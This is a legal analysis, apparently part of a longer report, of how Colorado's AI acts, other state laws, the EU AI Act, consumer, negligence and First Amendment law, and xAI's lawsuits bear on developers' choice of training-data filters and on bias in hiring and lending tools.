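Colorado enacted the first broad state law on AI discrimination in May 2024. It required developers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to use reasonable care against "known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination" (quoted in IAPP, *The Colorado AI Act*). The duty covered only risks from a system's intended and contracted uses. The law defined algorithmic discrimination to include any "unlawful differential treatment or impact" (quoted in BSA, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024), so a developer could breach the duty without intending to discriminate.

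Under Colorado's SB 24-205, a developer could earn a presumption that it had used reasonable care by following other parts of the act (Plural Policy, *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). For example, it had to give deployers a high-level summary of the training data and describe how it had checked the data's suitability (Shook, Hardy & Bacon, *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*). It also had to document how it had evaluated the system for bias (Vote Smart, *SB 24-205*).

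This would have put pressure on developers to choose filters carefully. Researchers had shown by 2021 that the C4 blocklist removed a disproportionate share of text labelled African American English, so a developer of a hiring tool that used a similar list could hardly have called that loss unforeseeable. The developer could still have argued that an effect on interviews was unforeseeable, since no study has measured one, but only after describing in writing what it had done to check.

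The duty never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, and a federal court then paused enforcement during a constitutional challenge. Governor Jared Polis, who had complained about the act's complexity when he signed it, approved a replacement on 14 May 2026.

### What Colorado developers must document from 2027

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027, unless the lawsuit delays it. It regulates automated technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, housing, education, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. The duty of care has gone, as have the risk-management programmes and impact assessments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Developers must instead give each deployer:

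- a statement of the system's intended uses and known harmful or inappropriate uses;
- a description of the categories of data used to train it, including personal data, "to the extent known";
- its known limitations and risks;
- instructions for using and monitoring it, and for human review of its output;
- whatever information the deployer needs for its own notices to consumers.

Categories of data are very broad, so a developer might satisfy the second item by listing web pages, books and example conversations, without mentioning that it had filtered the web pages or repeated the books. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from August, would require enough detail for a "meaningful understanding" of the data, including whether it is sensitive or biometric. That is stricter, but the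 draft doesn't mention filters or weights.

The third item could reveal more. A developer that has tested its hiring model and found that it misreads African American English probably has to disclose that limitation, but a developer that has never tested its model has no known limitation to disclose, which gives developers a reason not to test. The 2024 act weakened this incentive because it required reasonable care to protect against foreseeable risks as well as known ones.

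Under the August draft, a developer that withholds information as a trade secret must cite its legal authority for doing so and still satisfy the statute in a way that doesn't reveal the secret. A company that builds a product on another developer's system must reasonably obtain that developer's documents and pass them on. This would help an employer whose screening tool runs on someone else's language model, but only if the model's developer has to produce documents.

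A general-purpose developer can often avoid these duties fairly easily, even though it made most of the choices about data. The statute excludes systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language if nobody markets, configures or intends them for consequential decisions and their usage policy forbids that use. It also excludes the maker of a component that someone else builds into a decision system without the maker's actual knowledge.

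Within 30 days, the rejected applicant gets a notice explaining the decision and the technology's role in it. She can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and, if commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. She may learn that the tool used her employment history, but not which web pages in the training data shaped how the model evaluates it.

The draft rules could also help her answer Workday's argument that recruiters, not its tools, decide whom to reject. Under an interim draft of October 2026, Colorado would presume that an output materially influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it and the outcome was consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation,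 since a careful reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer could rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review, and it is much better placed than the applicant to know what the recruiter read.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030 he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation if he thinks correction is possible. He has said he will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations", which Crenshaw considers too vague to plan around.

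### How Colorado divides the fault

The replacement act provides that a developer or deployer may be liable under Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws for a decision that the technology materially influenced. Once someone proves discrimination, the court must divide fault between the two. For example, if an applicant wins $100,000 and the court finds the employer 70% at fault and the developer 30%, the developer's share is $30,000.

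A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, advertised, configured or agreed to. The seller of a résumé screener could easily meet that condition, while a general-purpose developer that forbids hiring uses probably wouldn't. The act also voids contract terms that would make either company pay for the other's discrimination. Without that rule, a large vendor might make every small employer agree to cover its losses.

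The text of Colorado's act leaves unclear whether it adds developers as a new class of defendant, so courts will have to decide. An applicant can argue that she needn't prove the developer was the employer's agent, because the act now expressly provides that developers "may be held liable". The developer can answer that the act creates no new private right to sue and only divides fault among companies that older laws already cover.

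If courts accept the applicant's reading, the choice of filter would matter, which it rarely does under federal law. The employer would have a reason to prove that the disparity came from the developer's data, because the more fault it shifts to the developer, the less it pays. It also has the contract, the documentation and the hiring records, so it may be able to investigate more effectively than the applicant. Complying with the documentation duties is not a defence for either company.

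### Four other states

California's Civil Rights Council issued employment regulations that took effect in October 2025. They forbid employers and other covered bodies to use an automated-decision system that discriminates, subject to the usual defences. They also define an employer's agent to include anyone who performs a traditional employer function on the employer's behalf, such as screening applicants, even if an automated system does some of the work. This definition codifies much of what Mobley had to argue in court. A company that only supplies a general model could still argue that it doesn't act on any employer's behalf.

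The regulations do not require bias testing, but a court can consider "anti-bias testing or similar proactive efforts", or the lack of them, as evidence. It can also consider the quality, scope and results of those efforts, how recent they are, and how the company responded to the results. A developer that compared two filters, found a gap and chose the worse one would therefore gain nothing from the testing. Covered companies must also keep automated-decision data for four years, including data used to develop or customise a system for a particular employer. That should preserve the data used to fine-tune a hiring tool for a customer, but not the web pages used to pretrain the underlying model.

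California's separate privacy rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They generally apply to larger businesses, and only where the technology substantially replaces human judgment. Those businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. But *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) notes an exception for tools that only assess applicants' ability to perform and that work without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on that exception would presumably want test results to support it.

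New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025. They cover employment, housing, lending and public accommodations, and they specifically address automated hiring tools. A company must show that a practice with a disparate impact is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, and it can still lose if there is a less discriminatory alternative. The rules apply to those the state's discrimination statute already covers, and the Division has said an employer can be liable for a tool another company built. The developer could be liable for aiding the employer's discrimination, but only if it knowingly gave substantial help. Testing isn't a separate defence, though its results could support or undermine the claim that a practice is necessary.

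Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion and similar decisions. Employers also may not use zip codes as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and must tell people when they use AI for these purposes. The provision applies only to employers, so a developer whose data filter caused the discriminatory effect has no duty under it, though its customers may ask about the filter. The provision doesn't mention testing or specify whether an employer can justify a discriminatory effect by business necessity. Courts will presumably have to decide the question of business necessity from the rest of the state's Human Rights Act.

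Texas's AI act, also in force since the start of 2026, takes the opposite approach. It applies to anyone who develops or deploys a system, but forbids doing so only with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A disparate impact "is not sufficient by itself to demonstrate an intent to discriminate". A developer who picks the cruder filter because it is cheap therefore does not break the act, whatever the filter does to applicants. The attorney general, who alone can enforce the act, may demand a description of the type of data used to train a system. A company also has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing. This defence fits oddly with a rule about intent, since developers rarely need a test to know what they intended.

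The Texas act doesn't remove the disparate-impact provisions in the state's older employment law or in Title VII. A Texas employer can still be liable for a tool's effects, even if the tool's developer isn't liable under the AI act.

| Law | Whom it can reach | What bias testing does |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, from 2027 | Developers and deployers | No defence |
| California's employment regulations | Employers and their agents | Evidence for or against the company |
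| New Jersey | Bodies covered by its discrimination statute, and those who knowingly aid them | No separate defence |
| Illinois | Employers | No stated defence |
| Texas's AI act | Developers and deployers who intend to discriminate | A defence if it uncovers the violation |

None of these five laws requires a company to test for bias. New York City requires it for hiring tools that largely replace human discretion. Employers there may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish selection or scoring rates by sex and race. But the city sets no maximum gap between groups, and the audit covers the tool's results rather than its training data.

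### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union comes closest to regulating the choice of filter. Article 10 of its AI Act governs the data used to train, validate and test high-risk systems, which include tools that screen job applications or assess people's creditworthiness. It applies to the provider, meaning the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.

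The article requires several things of a provider:

1. It must manage the data properly, including its design choices, the data's origin and steps such as labelling and cleaning.
2. It must examine the data for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them.
3. It must identify gaps in the data that could prevent compliance, and how to address them.
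4. It must use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, given the system's purpose.

For the developer with two filters, this means measuring what each one removes before relying on it, and comparing the remaining data with the people the system will assess rather than with the web. Suppose a German company sells a tool for ranking warehouse workers, many of whom learned German as adults. A filter that keeps only encyclopaedic prose could leave the data unrepresentative for ranking them, even if the data reflects German websites perfectly. But the article doesn't specify how representative the data must be, and a provider could comply while using a filter that still has some disparate effect.

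Looking for bias may require data on race, health or religion. For example, a developer can't compare selection rates for Roma and other applicants without some way of knowing who is Roma. EU privacy law restricts the use of such data, but Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems process it only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't work. Providers must limit access to the data, may not pass it to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias.

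Article 10 was due to apply to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. In 2026, EU legislators postponed that date to 2 December 2027 and set a later date for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

The article is hard to apply to general-purpose models. Their developers often don't provide the hiring system, and it is unsettled how far a provider must examine pretraining data that another company chose. An employer that repurposes a general chatbot to rank applicants can itself become the provider of a high-risk system, with duties covering data it has never seen.

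A separate part of the Act partly fills this gap. Developers of general-purpose models must document the type and origin of their training data and their "curation methodologies", such as filtering, and share this with companies that build on the model. The file they keep for regulators must also cover methods for detecting identifiable biases, where applicable. These duties began in August 2025 for new models, with exemptions for some openly released ones. They require much more than Colorado's categories of data, though a rejected applicant has no right to read the documents.

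### Indirect discrimination in Europe

To claim discrimination, the applicant relies on the EU's equality directives, which member states put into national law, rather than on the AI Act. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary.

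European law on indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact but differs in ways that help someone facing an opaque tool. EU directives cover neutral rules that "would put" a protected group at a particular disadvantage, so a claimant doesn't always need statistics on people who have already lost out. She has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then disprove it. In *Danfoss* (1989), women earned less on average under an opaque pay system, and the European Court of Justice made the employer prove that the system didn't discriminate. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected applicant has no right to see the file on the person hired, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything can count towards the presumption. A court could treat silence about a model's filters in the same way, at least if the silent party is the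 defendant.

The European test also lets courts openly weigh a measure's aim against the harm it causes. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity company had placed meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district to prevent tampering, but at an accessible height elsewhere. The court accepted that preventing fraud and abuse was a legitimate aim, but told the national court to consider whether less restrictive measures would work and, if not, whether the harm was still excessive. A developer could argue that its toxicity filter protects millions of users, an argument that counts for little in an American hiring case. But it would struggle to show that a crude word list was necessary when a more precise filter was available.

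Whether the developer can be the defendant depends largely on national law. As in America, the employer is the obvious target.

### Unfair practices

American consumer-protection law avoids some of these problems because it isn't limited to employers, landlords or lenders. The Federal Trade Commission Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices across much of the economy, and every state has a similar statute. As Gillis and colleagues explain, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

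Gillis and colleagues turn the unfairness and disparate-impact tests into measurable criteria and apply both to a simulated lender. They argue that regulators have been wrong to treat unfairness as the same thing as disparate impact. The two tests may give the same result for a particular model, but unfairness doesn't require a gap between groups.

A hypothetical case shows how weighing benefits against harm can change the result. Suppose a filter causes a lender's model to reject 200 creditworthy Black applicants, who each pay $500 more to borrow elsewhere, for a total harm of $100,000. The filter also makes the model more accurate overall, which saves 40,000 other borrowers $5 each, or $200,000. The lender would argue the practice isn't unfair because the benefits are twice the harm. Under disparate impact, where the law allows such a claim, the lender could still lose despite those savings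 if a less discriminatory alternative existed.

Alternatives can still matter under the unfairness test. If a more precise filter would preserve $190,000 of the savings and avoid the harm, a regulator could argue that the cruder filter's only real benefit is the remaining $10,000. Gillis and colleagues say that existing guidance leaves open how to weigh these factors, and even what counts as a substantial injury from an algorithm.

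The other elements seem easier for a borrower to prove. She can't avoid a filter she has never heard of, and going to another lender may not help if several use similar models. A job applicant must also show that she is a consumer, which is difficult because the employer bought the tool.

Federal agencies have tried to treat discrimination as an unfair practice but have mostly retreated. The Federal Trade Commission first made this claim in its case against Passport, a group of car dealers, though a dissenting commissioner objected that the unfairness statute isn't an anti-discrimination law. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau added discrimination to its examination manual for unfair practices, but a federal court vacated the change in 2023 and the Bureau dropped its appeal in 2025.

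State laws are now more promising. Gillis and colleagues report that nearly all of them let consumers sue, often with lower burdens of proof or extra damages. But seven states exempt most lenders, and 21 exempt insurers.

The clearest recent example is Massachusetts's settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, in July 2025. Attorney General Andrea Campbell alleged that Earnest violated consumer-protection and fair-lending law by failing to test its models for disparate impact. One model scored applicants partly on the average loan-default rate at their college, which allegedly penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Campbell also alleged that Earnest trained its models on arbitrary, discretionary decisions by its staff. Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million and to set up a system for testing and overseeing its models.

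The Earnest settlement combines the two kinds of law. Massachusetts had no statute ordering lenders to test their models, but its attorney general treated the lack of testing as part of the wrong, and the settlement then required Earnest to test. It also directly addressed a choice of training data. But Earnest both built the models and made the loans, so nobody had to decide whether a separate developer was responsible. The training data consisted of past lending decisions, which are much more closely connected to the harm than web pages are. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on the state's theory.

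Deception is a simpler claim to bring against a developer. If a developer advertises a hiring model as free of bias after its own tests have shown a gap between groups, the claim rests on the false statement, and an applicant's lawyers don't need to trace the gap to any training data. A developer can avoid this liability by making fewer claims about its model, but that doesn't help the people the model misjudges.

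Under consumer law, a regulator can also seek the deletion of a model as well as money, while ordinary hiring suits could rarely get a model deleted. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made the photo-storage company Everalbum delete face-recognition models it had developed with users' photos, after alleging that it had misled them about how it used the photos. That case was about consent rather than bias.

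### Negligence

Finally, an injured person could sue under ordinary negligence law, on which Colorado clearly modelled its 2024 duty. She would have to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused reasonably foreseeable harm.

Páez (2021), in *Negligent Algorithmic Discrimination*, explores negligence claims because disparate-impact plaintiffs seldom win. In one study he cites, they succeeded in 25.1% of federal trial-court decisions and 19.2% of appeals. Páez asks whether an employer can exercise due care in training its hiring model, and would treat a failure to do so as the breach. He concedes that causation and foreseeability are hard to prove for a model nobody fully understands, and suggests reinterpreting foreseeability to make the theory more plausible.

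Negligence law suits the choice of a filter fairly well in one respect, because a court can compare the developer's conduct with what careful developers do. A developer that never tested its toxicity classifier on different dialects would have to explain why it was unreasonable to expect a check that Dolma's builders found practical. Each published audit also makes it harder for later developers to excuse not knowing about such problems.

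The harm is a greater obstacle to a negligence claim than the breach. American courts generally don't award negligence damages for purely financial losses, such as a job someone never got, unless the parties had a special relationship. A developer of pretraining data has no relationship with the applicant. Páez's argument concerns employers, who at least receive the application.

The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault and causation in claims about AI. The EU's new product-liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026 and don't require proof of fault. But they compensate for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, and according to the preamble, discrimination alone doesn't trigger liability.

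## Whether choosing training data is protected speech

Every legal theory discussed so far, from disparate impact to negligence, assumes that a government may hold a developer responsible for its choice of data. xAI, which makes the language model Grok, disputes this, arguing that the First Amendment protects the choice of training data as speech. If xAI is right, courts would have to apply strict scrutiny to a law that forces a developer to change its data. The state would then have to prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which states rarely manage to do.

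### xAI's argument

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general on 9 April 2026, before the state replaced its 2024 act. It expected to owe the act's duty of reasonable care from 30 June, with a penalty of $20,000 per violation. In xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), the speech argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Building a model is expressive, because developers make value judgments at every stage and their models answer differently as a result.
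2. Choosing and weighting data is one of those judgments, so it is an editorial decision.
3. A duty to reduce disparate impact would force xAI to change its data, for example by "re-weighting training datasets".
4. The act exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination, so it favoured one viewpoint.

To illustrate the second premise, xAI imagines a model that names Nikola Jokić of the Denver Nuggets as the best basketball player because its training data links him most strongly with the sport. A developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Nuggets could change the answer by training the model on data that favours the local star, Shai Gilgeous-Alexander. Colorado presumably couldn't order the developer to restore the original answer.

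### Building a model as expression

The Supreme Court has often protected people who select or arrange other people's speech. In *Hurley* (1995), it unanimously reversed a Massachusetts court order requiring the organisers of Boston's St Patrick's Day parade to admit a gay, lesbian and bisexual group marching under its own banner. The Court reasoned that organisers shape a parade's message by choosing its contingents, even if they turn few groups away and have no single point to make.

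In *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that Colorado could not use its anti-discrimination law to require a designer who wanted to make wedding websites to make them for same-sex weddings too. Colorado had conceded that each website would be original, expressive work, so the justices did not have to decide what separates expression from an ordinary service.

*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is closer to AI. Florida and Texas had restricted how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. The Court sent both cases back for more analysis, but a majority said that a company engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether the same is true when an algorithm only gives users what their past behaviour suggests they want. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett questioned whether a company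 necessarily makes an expressive choice when it tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool determine which posts qualify.

These cases support the first premise for many design choices. A developer that instructs its model to be blunt about politics, as xAI does, is plausibly expressing a view about how people should discuss politics. But xAI goes further and describes "every choice" it makes in developing Grok as an expressive act, which is hard to accept for steps such as deleting duplicate web pages.

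### Data selection as editorial judgment

xAI's own account suggests that some data choices are more expressive than others. It describes the choice of pretraining text mostly as engineering, in which varied, high-quality text helps a model to generalise. It calls the writing of example conversations for post-training "an intensely editorial undertaking", because developers have to decide what an ideal answer to a controversial question looks like. This difference seems right. A person who writes a model answer about climate change is choosing words and a position, while a developer who deletes every page containing a listed word may never learn which positions those pages took.

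xAI also offers little evidence about its own data. Its evidence of editorial judgment consists mainly of Grok's published system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives with every query. It says that how Grok is designed and works is "irrelevant to this lawsuit". In *Hurley*, the Court could see which banner the organisers had refused and what it would have said in their parade. A court asked to protect a filter would want to know what the filter removes and why. The C4 blocklist, which its makers borrowed from another company, would be an unpromising example.

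A developer can reply that *Hurley* did not require a clear message or strict selection. This argument helps a developer that deliberately excludes propaganda or favours certain newspapers. It helps less if the developer uses a quality classifier, because the developer chooses the examples of good writing but the classifier selects the pages. Justice Barrett's doubt also applies here. No court appears to have ruled on whether filtering pretraining data is speech.

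The editorial argument could also hurt a developer in a discrimination case. An employer defending a hiring tool needs to show that it predicts job performance, and evidence that the developer chose the data to express its philosophy doesn't help with that. If that philosophy included views about race, an applicant's lawyer would want to quote it as evidence against the developer.

### Whether the duty forces a change

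xAI is partly right about the third premise. The 2024 act required developers to document how they had examined their data for bias and mitigated it, so legislators evidently expected some of them to change their data. One technique that xAI cites is to take a sentence such as "he worked as an engineer" and add a copy with "she". Trhlik and colleagues reduced stereotyping in small models with much the same method.

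But the duty covered only a system's intended and contracted uses. xAI's consumer terms already forbid high-stakes automated decisions about employment, credit or housing, while its business terms do not expressly forbid them. xAI could have added the same ban to its business terms and left its training data unchanged. It would have lost customers, since it says that businesses increasingly use Grok for decisions about lending, insurance and housing. xAI therefore had to choose between changing the model and giving up some of that business, which is a real burden but not an order to change Grok's output.

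xAI also argues that it would have to dilute or withhold accurate analysis to avoid unequal results. That doesn't follow from the disparate-impact test, because an employer may keep a job-related tool unless there is another that serves its needs with less impact. The act defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful" treatment or impact, which suggests that those defences would have applied. A conflict with accuracy would arise mainly if a court read the law to require an alternative that predicts performance slightly less well.

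### An essay and a ranking

Suppose a user asks Grok whether employers should consider race, and it writes an essay against affirmative action. A law that penalised xAI for the essay's position would very likely be unconstitutional. Now suppose an employer asks Grok to rank 200 nurses, and it puts most of the older ones near the bottom. The ranking is also text, and xAI argues that users have a right to receive all of Grok's recommendations as speech, but the employer is using the ranking to decide whom to interview.

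The best case for Colorado is *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006). Congress had threatened to withhold federal money from universities whose law schools did not give military recruiters the same access as other employers. The schools objected to the military's exclusion of openly gay people and argued that hosting recruiters would make them endorse that policy. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the law regulated what schools did for recruiters and left the schools free to criticise the policy. Sending emails about a recruiter's visit was speech, but the law required it only as part of the help schools gave recruiters. The Court compared this with the ban on race discrimination in hiring, under which an employer must take down a sign that reads "White Applicants Only".

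In an older case about job advertisements, *Pittsburgh Press* (1973), a newspaper sorted the advertisements into columns by sex and argued that the layout was an editorial decision. The Court upheld an order to stop, 5 to 4, because the columns helped employers to discriminate illegally. A ranking made for an employer resembles those columns more than it resembles the parade in *Hurley*. The analogy is imperfect because the columns showed an open preference for one sex, and a ranking can have a disparate impact without doing so. *Hurley* also differs because the organisers objected to a message and hadn't tried to stop gay people from marching in other groups, while a rejected nurse isn't asking the model to carry a message.

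Some outputs are harder to classify. Colorado's 2024 act covered any content used as a basis for an important decision, and xAI objects that this would include interview questions and a spreadsheet of applicants' grades. These are reasonable complaints about the law's breadth, but they don't show that a ranking is protected speech.

A more serious difficulty is that the same training data shapes both the model's essays and its rankings of job applicants. If a developer reweights its pretraining data to treat older nurses fairly, the model's essays about age may change too. Courts usually allow a law aimed at conduct to have incidental effects on speech if it serves an important interest and doesn't restrict much more speech than necessary. An order to fine-tune a separate version for hiring, or to stop offering the model for hiring, would probably meet that test. An order to rebuild the pretraining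 data would be much harder to defend because it would affect every conversation with the model. A rejected applicant therefore has both a constitutional and a practical reason to propose changes late in training.

### The diversity exemption

The definition of algorithmic discrimination in Colorado's 2024 act excluded using a system solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" in order to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. xAI calls this viewpoint discrimination because the state would punish one kind of disparate impact and permit another.

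The exemption does favour a policy, but whether it applied depended on what a company did. A company could have used it to recruit more widely even if it thought diversity programmes foolish, and could still have been liable for a biased ranking even if it praised them. xAI relies on *R.A.V. v. St. Paul* (1992), where the Court struck down a city's ban on certain hateful symbols. But the Court also explained in that case that a general ban on discriminatory conduct, such as Title VII, may incidentally cover some words.

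The parties could also disagree about how much the exemption allowed. Expanding an applicant pool might only mean advertising jobs in more places, which changes who applies but not who is chosen. xAI reads the exemption as also letting a developer adjust its model to favour some groups. On that reading, the exemption raises a serious problem about the equal treatment of applicants, not about the expression of ideas.

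Even if xAI won this point, the duty of care might have survived. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), which xAI cites, the Court found that an exception to a ban on automated calls favoured some speech over other speech. It removed the exception and kept the ban.

### The Justice Department and the stay

The federal government joined the case on 24 April 2026. According to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the court allowed it to intervene the same day because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entitles the United States to join equal-protection cases that the Attorney General certifies as important. The government's complaint concerns equal protection, not speech. The Justice Department (2026) objected that Colorado required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted discrimination meant to advance diversity.

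*DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026), a summary from the law firm Jenner & Block, separates the government's argument into two claims. The first is that the act "compels discrimination", because companies would adjust their models by race and sex to avoid liability. The second is that it "authorizes discrimination" through the exemption. The Office of Legal Counsel made the first argument about Title VII six weeks later. That argument doesn't depend on whether choosing data is speech, so the government could win even if xAI's main theory failed. It would also threaten disparate-impact laws unrelated to AI.

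Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge ordered the pause on 27 April. The order, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reproduces it, bars the attorney general from starting enforcement against anyone, although Cooper and colleagues describe the agreement as protecting xAI. It also covers any replacement passed in the same legislative session, including the act Governor Polis signed in May. xAI must ask for a preliminary injunction, an order blocking the law while the case continues, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The attorney general can't act on any violation that occurs no later than 14 days after the court rules on that request.

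Suppose Colorado adopts its rules on 15 January 2027. xAI would have until 12 February to file, and if the court ruled on 1 May, the attorney general could pursue only violations after 15 May. For several months, the new act would formally apply, but the state could never punish companies for ignoring it during that time. The order doesn't mention private suits under Colorado's older discrimination laws.

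*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the rules for 26 October. By 16 November, the docket showed no injunction request, amended complaint or dismissal, so no court has ruled on xAI's speech argument against Colorado.

The court may never have to decide these claims. The privacy group EPIC points out in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that the replacement law removes many of the provisions at issue, which could make some or all of the claims moot. The third premise depends on the duty of care and the fourth on an exemption from that duty, so both matter little once the duty is gone. xAI could amend its complaint to challenge what remains, mainly the documentation duties and the rule that divides fault between developers and deployers.

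xAI would find it awkward to attack the fault rule, because its complaint named the Civil Rights Act, the Fair Housing Act and Colorado's own anti-discrimination act as less restrictive ways to fight discrimination, and the replacement law relies on such older laws. xAI described these statutes as bans on intentional discrimination, but the two federal ones also cover disparate impact. If the First Amendment protected a developer from Colorado's 2024 duty, the same reasoning might protect it from a disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

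Sequeira (2026) reports in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a federal proposal in July still singled out the act after the repeal.

### Disclosing data instead of changing it

A law that requires a developer to describe its training data burdens speech differently from one that requires it to use different data. Under a disclosure law, the developer has to publish something it would rather keep private, but it doesn't have to change what its model produces. California's AB 2013, a disclosure law in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must address twelve topics, including where the data came from, how much there is, and whether it contains copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text.

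One of the topics concerns filtering. A developer must disclose whether it cleaned, processed or modified the data, and why. It could probably comply by writing that it removed low-quality and harmful pages to make its model safer. The rejected applicant would then know that a filter existed, but not whether it removed more text in her dialect.

xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that it made two constitutional claims, that California was taking its trade secrets in violation of the Fifth Amendment and forcing it to speak in violation of the First.

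#### Three standards of review

Whether the speech claim succeeds depends largely on which test the court applies. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests, two of them named after Supreme Court cases from the 1980s.

| Test | When courts use it | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | By default, when a law dictates what someone must say | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
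| *Central Hudson* | For commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | For factual, uncontroversial disclosures in commercial speech | The disclosure is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

Courts uphold most disclosure laws under *Zauderer* and few under strict scrutiny. But judges disagree about what counts as commercial speech and whether *Zauderer* applies beyond misleading advertisements.

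On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for central California, refused to block AB 2013. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* excerpts the ruling. Bernal thought the disclosures the law requires were probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between models. Someone with a medical question, for instance, might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data.

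xAI argued that California was really trying to influence what models say by exposing biased data. Bernal replied that the language about bias came from a union federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute suggested a plan to control outputs. Colorado's 2024 act was different, because its duty of care required developers to guard against a particular effect of their models.

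Bernal then chose *Central Hudson*, although he was inclined to think that the law would also pass *Zauderer*. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could use the information. But he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since evidence might show that the summaries were of little use or that California demanded more than it needed. He ruled only that xAI had not yet shown that it was likely to win.

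#### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. In May it told the appeals court that the decision was "flawed from top to bottom", reports Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, filed a brief on 22 July that favours California. As summarised in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the brief urges a relaxed test for laws that promote accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit doesn't appear to have ruled since then, so AB 2013 remains in force.

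The Ninth Circuit has ruled both ways on laws that require companies to disclose information. Sokhansanj and Arnold recount that in 2019 it upheld a city's rule that shops warn customers about radiation from phones carried in pockets. In 2024 it blocked two California laws. One made social media companies report on how they handled topics such as hate speech and misinformation, and the other made online businesses assess the risk that children would see harmful content. Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that legislators should ask for facts and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. They think training-data laws are easier to defend when they require companies to disclose sources than when they require an assessment of possible bias.

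This advice is sensible but inconvenient for the applicant. A list of sources is easy to defend but tells her little. She would learn much more from an assessment of how a filter affects Black applicants, though that is easier to attack. Counts may be a workable compromise, because a developer could publish how often a word list flags text about each group, as Stranisci and colleagues recommended, without agreeing that anything is wrong. A developer might still object that the choice of groups reflects the state's opinions.

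Colorado's remaining duties also differ in how much judgment they require. The categories of data used in training are facts, while describing a system's harmful uses and limitations requires more judgment. But the developer gives that description to its own customers, which makes it look more like commercial speech than a public report does.

### The federal government as a buyer

The federal government is also putting pressure on data choices, from the opposite direction. President Trump's executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", signed on 23 July 2025, limits agencies to buying language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Their developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Diversity, equity and inclusion is the order's main example of a dogma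 to avoid, and is defined to include "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

If a vendor breaks these terms and does not correct the problem, the contract must allow the agency to charge the vendor for removing the model. But vendors can meet part of the neutrality requirement by disclosing their system prompts, specifications or test results.

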